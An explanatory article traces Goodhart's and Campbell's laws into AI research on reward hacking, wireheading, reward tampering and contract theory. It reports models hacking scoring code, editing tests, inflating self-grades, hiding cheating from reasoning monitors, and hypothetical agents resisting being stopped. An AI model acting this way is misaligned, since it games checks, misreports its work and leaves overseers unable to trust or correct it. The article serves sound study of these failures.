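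Goodhart's sentence also changed as people repeated it. In the version from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, reproduced in the profile *Charles Goodhart*, a regularity that a government relies on "will collapse" rather than "will tend to collapse". Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, gave it its most popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart described a government trying to control one quantity through its relationship with another, whereas Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity, applies to any organization, and omits "tend to".

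### The optimizer's curse

A measure can mislead even when nobody reacts to it. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the *optimizer's curse*. If someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, the result will on average be worse than estimated, even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high. A similar problem in auctions was already known as the winner's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the alignment website Arbital, illustrates the winner's curse with an item worth $10 to every bidder. If each bids $10 plus or minus a random error, the winner has probably overpaid.

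The size of the disappointment depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that someone has to choose among 100 options. Each option's true value V is drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chooser sees only a score:

S = V + E

where the error E is also standard normal and independent of V. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Since V and E vary equally, half of any score is, on average, true value:

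E[V | S] = S/2

The expected true value of the chosen option is therefore about 1.77, half its expected score. It is still a good choice, since an option picked at random would have an expected value of 0. Considering more options also helps, as the best of 10,000 has an expected score of about 5.45 and an expected true value of about 2.72.

The result changes when the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution, for example, also looks like a bell curve, but its extremes are so frequent that its mean is undefined. If the errors in the example follow a standard Cauchy distribution, the winning score among 100 options is typically about 46. A true value near 46 is practically impossible, so almost all of the score must be error, and the winner's expected true value is only about 0.06. With 10,000 options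 it falls to about 0.0006, so considering more options brings the choice closer to a random one.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the errors in a score are heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true value, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. They also tested several *reward models*, the networks that chatbot developers train to predict how people would rate an answer, and found errors consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but other sources of reward could have heavier tails.

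Smith and Winkler proposed reducing each estimate according to how unreliable it is. In the example with normal errors, this means halving every score, which corrects the chooser's expectations but does not change the choice. The adjustment can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Yudkowsky imagines five actions worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five that would each lose $20, with estimates typically off by $100. The highest estimate among the harmful actions averages about $96, compared with about $12 among the good ones, so someone who trusts the estimates will usually choose a harmful action. Reducing the noisy estimates solves this, but only if the chooser knows how noisy they are.

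The optimizer's curse may also have affected the central banks. Each picked the measure of money with the best record, and some of those records were probably lucky. Luck would explain why a chosen measure later did no better than the others, but not why the chosen measures did worse, as Goodhart observed. Their worse performance suggests that people were reacting to the targets.

### From economics to AI

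*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made reward hacking one of five research problems and cited Goodhart's law as one of several causes. In one example, designers notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so they reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. In another, a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes. The paper also considered programs that interfere with the reward signal itself, which researchers now call reward tampering. Amodei and his colleagues imported Goodhart's law from economics, citing it by name and applying it to a new kind of system.

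Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. He wrote V for what people value and U for the measure that an AI system maximizes instead. A system that searches for high values of U will tend to find places where U is higher than V, just as a buyer who picks the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. The system only has to be good at finding high values of U; it doesn't have to be hostile to people or know what V is. A more capable system can search more possibilities and find smaller errors in U.

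One possible solution is to have the system treat U as an uncertain estimate and act cautiously where it is unsure. Yudkowsky objected that the designers would still have to define what U is an estimate of, and could get this definition wrong. In his example, they define human values in terms of human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it is uncertain and listens when people tell it to stop. Later it scans a brain and concludes that, under the definition it was given, the best outcome is to give everyone heroin. It is now certain, so telling it to stop no longer changes its estimate.

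This argument is about possible systems, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had convincingly written out the conditions under which maximizing U would harm V. He credited the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with observing that when two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. The same is true in the example of 100 options with normal errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso later supplied one set of conditions, based on the tails of the distributions.

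Garrabrant argued that several different mechanisms were being called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, developed four:

- **Regressional Goodhart:** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The best-looking of 100 options is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic variant, and impossible to avoid with any inexact measure.
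- **Extremal Goodhart:** Selection reaches extreme cases in which the usual relationship no longer holds. Wind speed rises with height near the ground in a predictable way, but the relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A rule learned near the ground would be a bad guide to conditions far above it.
- **Causal Goodhart:** The person using the measure breaks the relationship by intervening. Someone may choose a site for windmills because it is windy and then build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without any effect on learning.
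- **Adversarial Goodhart:** Someone else with different goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a less obvious adversarial case that needs no reward. A school might choose textbooks by their reviews, which reflect partly quality and partly luck. A publisher who knows this can make sure its most profitable books are the ones with undeserved good reviews. Profit and quality may be unrelated among all textbooks, but the ones the school selects will tend to be profitable for the publisher.

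The four variants need different remedies. More accurate measurement reduces regressional errors but doesn't stop people from breeding cobras for a bounty. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their categories do not match the original discussions, since neither Goodhart nor Campbell set out a formal definition. Goodhart's own example, in which banks invent new assets, is closest to the adversarial variant. AI researchers who cite his law for the statistical effect of choosing the highest score are describing something he didn't discuss.

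### Defining and measuring reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average and J₂(π) the proxy reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

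The proxy and true rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, so a system could switch to a policy with a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot earns one point of true reward for each of two rooms it cleans, a kitchen and a bedroom, but its proxy reward counts only the kitchen. If it can only clean nothing, the kitchen, or both rooms, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable. If the robot can also clean just the bedroom every day, or clean just the kitchen on six days out of ten and nothing on the other four, then switching from the bedroom policy to the kitchen policy cuts the average true reward from 1 to 0.6 and raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.6.

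Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. If the system can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Two such sums can always agree about which changes are improvements only if their weights are proportional in every respect that policies can affect. Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable under this definition, including many that would do little harm, and the definition does not measure how much true reward a system would lose.

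Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this loss in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to about 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked how the gold score changed.

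They used two methods of optimization. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, as in the example of 100 options. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to produce answers that the proxy prefers. To compare the two, the team measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original, using d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between distributions called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both methods raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. The team fitted the change in gold score with two formulas:

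best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gold score has risen by 1.25 at the peak, and choosing from more answers lowers it.

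The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the team could predict how much better a larger one would do. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the four variants of Goodhart's law to interpret their curves. They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart and did not expect their models to be capable enough for the adversarial variant.

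Designers choose proxies that work reasonably well under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with lower true reward than the ordinary one. This excludes many of the harmless disagreements between proxy and true reward that Skalse and colleagues' earlier definition includes. The paper also proves that penalizing a system for visiting unusual states can guarantee that it does no worse than the ordinary policy. The more common penalty, for choosing unusual actions, offers less protection, since a few slightly unusual actions can lead to completely different states.

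Reward hacking now occurs outside laboratory setups. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had hacked the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that this might partly be because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's language models, by contrast, had to find the weaknesses of a proxy by trial and error.

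Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when reward hacking would be disastrous as well as wasteful. They point out that most known examples are benign and designers can usually fix the objective. Their theory covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. They compare two extremes. A robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and do little harm, because it has no information about the world. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly generated reward function would use all its abilities to bring about high-scoring outcomes, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these extremes.

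Under their conditions, an agent that is capable enough and maximizes a fixed proxy will produce a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. They measure this in bits. If the designer conveys preferences through a message of k bits, such as a compressed set of human judgments, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

where r* is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy and I is the amount of information that one contains about the other. A safe proxy would need so much information that k would be impractically large. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, which resembles the peak in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves.

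This result depends heavily on the assumptions that nearly all possible outcomes are almost worthless to people, that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy, and that the objective stays fixed. The last assumption does not hold when a company monitors its system and corrects the reward, unless the system becomes able to prevent corrections. The theory is therefore most useful for identifying which of these conditions designers should avoid.

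### How people adapt to being measured

AI researchers gave the older warnings definitions, proofs and curves that show how much optimization is too much, but they mostly left out the people. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, the judge was a frozen model, so its standards could not change as a human judge's might through boredom or pressure from a manager. Skalse and colleagues and Marklund and colleagues also treat the true reward as fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant cite Campbell and include people who exploit a measure, but they define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a measure and a goal. That covers only the first half of Campbell's law. The second half is that the activity being measured also gets worse, as in Texarkana, where the test scores became misleading and the pupils got a worse education.

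Strathern made a similar point about universities, arguing that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits" and tracing the practice partly to their own long history of examinations. The popular version of Goodhart's law has largely displaced this concern. The blog post *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* recounts often hearing technology workers cite Goodhart, and quotes Cat Hicks's comment that "most of the time we mean Campbell's law".

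AI developers, like other institutions, adapt to being measured. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The optimizer's curse explains part of the problem, because even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors too high. Campbell's law explains why a company would test 27 versions and publish only the best result, since customers and investors were watching the ranking.

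The same thing can happen to a measure that researchers use to monitor a model. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that they could often detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning, because the model would state its intention to cheat. When they trained a model not to do this, it stopped stating its intentions but went on cheating. The written reasoning had been informative partly because nobody had used it to control the model, much as Campbell thought the Chicago census was trustworthy because little depended on it.

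Campbell's remedies were institutional. He recommended studying indicators that had stayed fairly free of corruption, such as the cost-of-living index, and copying whatever protected them. In Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered the cheating, and in Seattle the teachers' union monitored a similar project. Like many others, Campbell also thought that using several imperfect measures would help, although he noted that Ridgway doubted it. These remedies depend on someone with access to the activity itself and no stake in the score, rather than on a better reward function. That condition is hard to meet if, as Goodhart warned, the authority that set the target also wants to report success.

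## Wireheading as reward tampering

One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of Goodhart's law differs from the others because it involves falsifying a measurement rather than exploiting a weakness in it. A teacher changes her pupils' grades, even though the exam may measure learning very well. When an AI system does something similar to its own reward, researchers call it *reward tampering*. The older name is *wireheading*, and the idea came from experiments on rats.

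### Rats and rules

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of their brains. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button that delivered it, and even forgot to eat and sleep. An animal normally has to find and eat food to get this kind of reward, but the button supplied it without the food. The name "wireheading" comes from science fiction, where Larry Niven used it in a 1969 novella.

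Eurisko, a computer program, did something comparable in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it to discover new ideas in fields such as number theory, circuit design and a naval war game. It worked with heuristics, rules of thumb written as small pieces of code, and could write new ones. Each heuristic had a score of up to 1,000, called its Worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program also recorded who had created each concept. At first the creator was always Lenat, but the names of heuristics gradually replaced his.

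Lenat (1983) reported that H59, one of the first heuristics written by his program EURISKO, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues could not see why until they monitored it and found that whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally kept a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

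Lenat's definition of Worth was sound, since a rule that helps to find good ideas deserves a high score. But H59 had falsified the evidence for its score, so Lenat kept the definition and stopped rules from altering the evidence.

### The delusion box

Theorists came to the problem through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computing power. Hibbard (2014) recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter discussed in 2005 how AIXI, or any advanced system that gets its reward from people, might manipulate or threaten them to get more. Hibbard admitted that the objection applied to his own 2001 proposal to reward AI systems for signs of happiness in people's faces,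 voices and body language. He imagined a machine that earns its reward by helping someone and then operates on that person's brain so that the reward no longer depends on helping. According to an entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a formal shape. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it:

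o = d(oᵉ)

where oᵉ is what the environment sends, o is what the agent receives, and d is a program that the agent chooses. Reward is part of the observation, so a reinforcement learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, for ever.

The agent does not have to be certain that it has such a box. Let p be the probability it gives to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has the box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), because without a box the agent could at best earn 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

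p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that would otherwise earn 0.5 on average will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that do not maximize reward. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes can use the box to make the goal appear achieved. An agent that tries to predict its observations can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau presented these conclusions as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with rigorous proofs.

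In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter asked whether AIXI would take drugs, which he described as "hacking the reward system". He answered that it probably would not, because an early death would reduce its long-run reward. He also referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who had argued that their agent differs from a human drug user because it can still reason and receive information from the world. In a simplified case where the environment can overwrite the agent's code, they found that a reinforcement learning agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that only tries to survive. The risk of death therefore gives the agent a reason to protect itself and its box, but not to return to its task.

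Demonstrations of this behaviour are easy to build. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. The example illustrates the argument but is weak evidence about real systems, because the programmers put the tile there.

### The wrong reward and the corrupted signal

A cleaning robot can exploit a badly chosen reward or tamper with how the reward is measured. Suppose it earns a point for every mess it cleans up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that such a robot may make messes on purpose so that it can clean them up. Its camera and scoring program work perfectly, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Now suppose the robot earns points for a clean room, which a program judges from the camera's pictures, and it covers the lens. A clean room is the right thing to reward, but the pictures no longer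 show the room.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, express the difference mathematically. An ordinary action affects what the scorer observes only by changing the state of the world:

P(o | s, a) = P(o | s)

where a is the action, s is the resulting state and o is the observation. Mopping the floor satisfies the equation. Covering the lens does not, because the same dirty room now produces a different picture.

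The boundary depends on how the designers describe the situation. If the "state" includes the cover on the lens, the equation holds again. If they had told the robot to make sure that no mess was in view, covering the lens would follow the instruction exactly, and the fault would lie in the reward. A more practical test is what would solve the problem. Designers can stop the first robot by rewarding clean rooms instead of cleaning, but they cannot stop the second by rewriting the scoring program alone. If the program gives no points for a black picture, the robot can point the camera at a clean wall, and a program that receives only the picture cannot detect that the rest of the room is dirty. The designers need another source of information, such as a camera the robot cannot reach.

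Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, deliberately treated both problems as one. In their framework each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which a corruption function C turns into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C can differ from state to state. The framework covers a program that learned to circle a lagoon in a boat-racing game, hitting the same targets and losing every race. It also covers an imaginary house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. In both cases the observed reward R̂ is high and the true reward Ṙ is low, and the agent sees only R̂.

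"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) proves that, without further assumptions, no agent can deal reliably with corrupted rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so for every world with true reward Ṙ there is another with true reward 1 − Ṙ, where the corruption differs so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. Suppose a robot observes high rewards both for baking cakes and for standing in the shower. In one world, the designers want cakes, and a faulty sensor makes the shower look good. In the other, they want the robot to stand in the shower, and a fault makes baking cakes look good. Whatever the agent does for t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so if it does well in one it does badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

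"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", by Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a house robot that receives maximum reward in the shower because its reward sensor short-circuits there. The robot can do better if it learns the shower's value while it is somewhere else, for example from a supervisor's judgments or from stories about what people value. Everitt and colleagues point out that the cooperative game between a person and a robot described by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues is less secure, because the robot might systematically misread the person's actions in one state and conclude that they want to stay there.

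In 2019 Everitt and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, separated the problems again. They defined reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and excluded cases where an agent merely games its reward function. They distinguished tampering with the function, or with the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives, which is the delusion box problem under a new name. In their example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses a point for each rock. It could rewrite the scoring program so that rocks also earn points, or feed the program a false picture of the area.

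One way to discourage the agent from rewriting its reward program, which several researchers had already discussed, is to make it judge all its plans by its present reward function. It would then rate a future full of rocks as bad, even if a rewritten program would score it highly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compares this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict. This remedy does not stop the agent from falsifying the picture, so Everitt and colleagues needed a separate design principle for that. It may also give the agent a reason to prevent its designers from correcting the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

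Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, tried to remove the incentive to tamper with reward. They designed a version of AIXI that eventually learns that nothing it does in the outside world affects its reward, so it has no reason to seek power there. Their proof relies on an assumption about how the agent learns, and they tested that assumption only empirically.

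### How one name came to cover both

"Reward hacking" used to have a narrower meaning. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2017 that earlier work had mostly dealt with wireheading, and they cited Hutter's 2005 book for "reward hacking" as another name for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had broadened the term in 2016. The paper lists wireheading last among six causes of reward hacking, and Amodei and colleagues thought it seemed particularly difficult to avoid. They cited Ring and Orseau and proposed experiments with more realistic delusion boxes, but they cited neither Lenat nor Olds and Milner. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), put "reward hacking" and "wireheading" in one heading and acknowledged that many of the paper's problems were not new.

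The broader term, "reward hacking", is useful because it isn't limited to very capable agents, which had been the worry with wireheading. Amodei and his colleagues showed that much simpler systems could also earn reward in ways nobody intended. But the term also groups together problems that need different solutions. Under the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, a robot that makes messes and a robot that covers its camera are both reward hacking, since both raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a type of reward hacking but argue that the solutions "differ fundamentally". Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better reward, and wireheading calls for a system that cannot control its reward signal. Specialists such as Everitt and Hutter (2018) had kept the distinction, listing wireheading, delusion boxes and misspecified rewards separately,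 with remedies for each.

An experiment by Africa and Ting shows why the distinction matters. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was also the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside score, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. A better definition of a good summary would not have helped, because the model set its own reward. Separating the grade from the reward reduced the gap between grade and accuracy from about 0.92 to 0.55, and the remaining gap was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral-7B, the other model, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so a model that does its task well may still be tampering with its reward.

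### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents face both problems in their ordinary work. An agent usually edits a collection of files, and the resulting program counts as correct if it passes the tests. *Truthgate* (2026) observes that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the files the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls. An agent may write a program that passes the visible tests but does not work in general, or it may alter the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies both as reward hacking but separates them into "visible-test overfitting" and two kinds of "tampering".

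Hidden tests, which the agent has not seen, are a good remedy for overfitting. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how often agents pass visible and hidden tests on 30 large programming tasks, and reports that the gap grows as the tasks become more complex. Hidden tests also reveal some tampering, but only if the agent cannot access them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in an environment that made it easy. A language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. The benchmark ImpossibleBench consists of tasks that no honest solution can pass. According to *Truthgate*'s summary of the results, leading models often pass them anyway, sometimes by changing the tests.

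These papers draw on the older literature to different degrees. Africa and Ting cite Olds and Milner, Yudkowsky, and Ring and Orseau, but not Lenat. *Truthgate* cites work on reward tampering by language models. *SpecBench* traces reward hacking to a 2020 article by Victoria Krakovna and others and to Skalse and colleagues. Krakovna also worked on both papers by Everitt and colleagues, so a reader who followed her work would soon find the research on wireheading. Some old remedies have returned too. *Truthgate* checks coding agents against a record they cannot edit, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code, but the precaution is obvious enough that the later researchers could easily have thought of it independently.

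Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Its estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

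| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far more capable than its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR said this had not changed its conclusions.

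METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This covers both tampering and some ordinary reward hacking, and METR's post does not cite the wireheading literature. The distinction hardly matters for estimating a time horizon, since either kind of cheating makes a success uninformative, but it matters more to developers who want to stop the behaviour. If they penalize the cheating they detect, the detector becomes part of the reward process, and the model may learn to hide its cheating, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade the monitoring.

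## Agency theory and incomplete contracts as outer alignment

Employers also find that punishing misconduct they can see may teach people to hide it. Economists treat this as part of the *principal–agent problem*, which arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent who may want different things and usually knows more about the work. The principal's main tool is a contract that sets out what the agent will receive and in which circumstances. Alignment researchers, especially those working on outer alignment, study a similar problem with reward functions.

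### Hidden actions and unmeasured tasks

The agent's extra knowledge can take several forms. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes *moral hazard*, where the principal cannot see what the agent does, from *adverse selection*, where the principal cannot tell beforehand what kind of agent they are dealing with. In cases of *non-verifiability*, both sides know what happened but cannot prove it to a court.

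Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate moral hazard with a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if he works hard and one-third if he does not. On a fixed wage he has no reason to make the effort, and the employer can expect $1,000 before wages. If the employer offers a $100 bonus for a good find, working hard raises the miner's expected bonus by about $33, and he will do it if he minds the effort less than he values that amount. The employer can then expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

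The bonus also exposes the miner to luck, since he may work hard and find little. Economists spent years on this tension between incentives and risk, but it did not explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could easily measure output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that most jobs combine several tasks, some much easier to measure than others.

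In their model, the agent divides effort t among several tasks at a personal cost C(t), and the principal gains a benefit B(t). The principal sees only noisy measurements x and pays a wage of α·x + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is a list of bonus rates. The best contract maximizes

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that the agent will choose whichever t suits them best. Here r is how much the agent dislikes risk and Σ describes the noise in the measurements, so the last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck.

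Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and does not mind how she divides them. Without a bonus, she has no reason to neglect anything her head teacher considers important. If she gets even a small bonus for her pupils' test scores, she earns more by moving time from class discussion to test practice, so she moves all of it. If lessons with no discussion are nearly worthless, the best bonus is zero. Few real teachers are so indifferent to how they spend their time, but the general result is similar. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for the agent's attention.

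Goodhart's law holds that targets distort behaviour, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also shows how an employer can respond. The employer can weaken the bonus. They can also restrict competing activities, which is why a salesperson on commission may have more freedom to run personal errands in working hours than a bureaucrat on a salary. Or they can divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

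### Contracts with gaps

Even a principal who could measure everything could not write a contract for every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A *complete* contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are *incomplete* because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some events are hard to prove.

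Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and then Hart and John Moore, asked who should make the decisions that a contract does not cover. In their theory, the owner of the assets has that right, so it matters who owns them. Suppose a driver makes deliveries for a shop under a contract that doesn't specify how carefully to look after the van. If the driver's decisions outside the contract affect their joint profit more than the shopkeeper's do, the driver should own the van. Hart and Holmstrom shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, and *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* (Vaitilingam, 2016) quotes the committee's chairman crediting them with tools to analyse who holds control as well as who gets paid.

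### Reward functions as contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued that a reward function is in effect an incomplete contract with a machine. The table largely follows their comparison.

| Contract theory | AI training |
|---|---|
| Principal | Designers, users and others the system affects |
| Agent | The AI system |
| Terms of payment | The reward function |
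| Moral hazard | Behaviour that the designers cannot see when they assign reward |
| Tasks that are hard to measure | Qualities that the reward leaves out |
| Events nobody thought of | Side effects the designers did not foresee |
| Cost of drafting more terms | Cost of engineering a better reward |
| Terms a court could not check | Goals that no known technique can teach |
| Renegotiation | Changing the reward after seeing how the system behaves |

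Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. Some gaps are deliberate. Two companies may leave a contract term open until they know more, and a designer may release a system with a simple reward and revise it later. Designers also sometimes hide information from a network. For example, a model trained on computer-generated images may work better on real ones if it cannot distinguish the two.

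The analogy between human agents and AI systems is imperfect, as its proponents acknowledge. A human agent has their own interests, and the principal pays them to put those aside. Designers choose an AI system's goal, so in principle it matches their own. A conflict arises when the reward differs from what the designers value, and then even a simple system will increase its reward at their expense.

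A bonus does not change a miner's preference for an easy day, whereas reinforcement learning changes the system itself. The agents in CoinRun were correctly rewarded for reaching the coin and still learned to run to the right. Agency theory usually takes the agent's preferences as given, so it does little to explain how a system comes to have the wrong ones. The comparison therefore suits outer alignment better than inner alignment.

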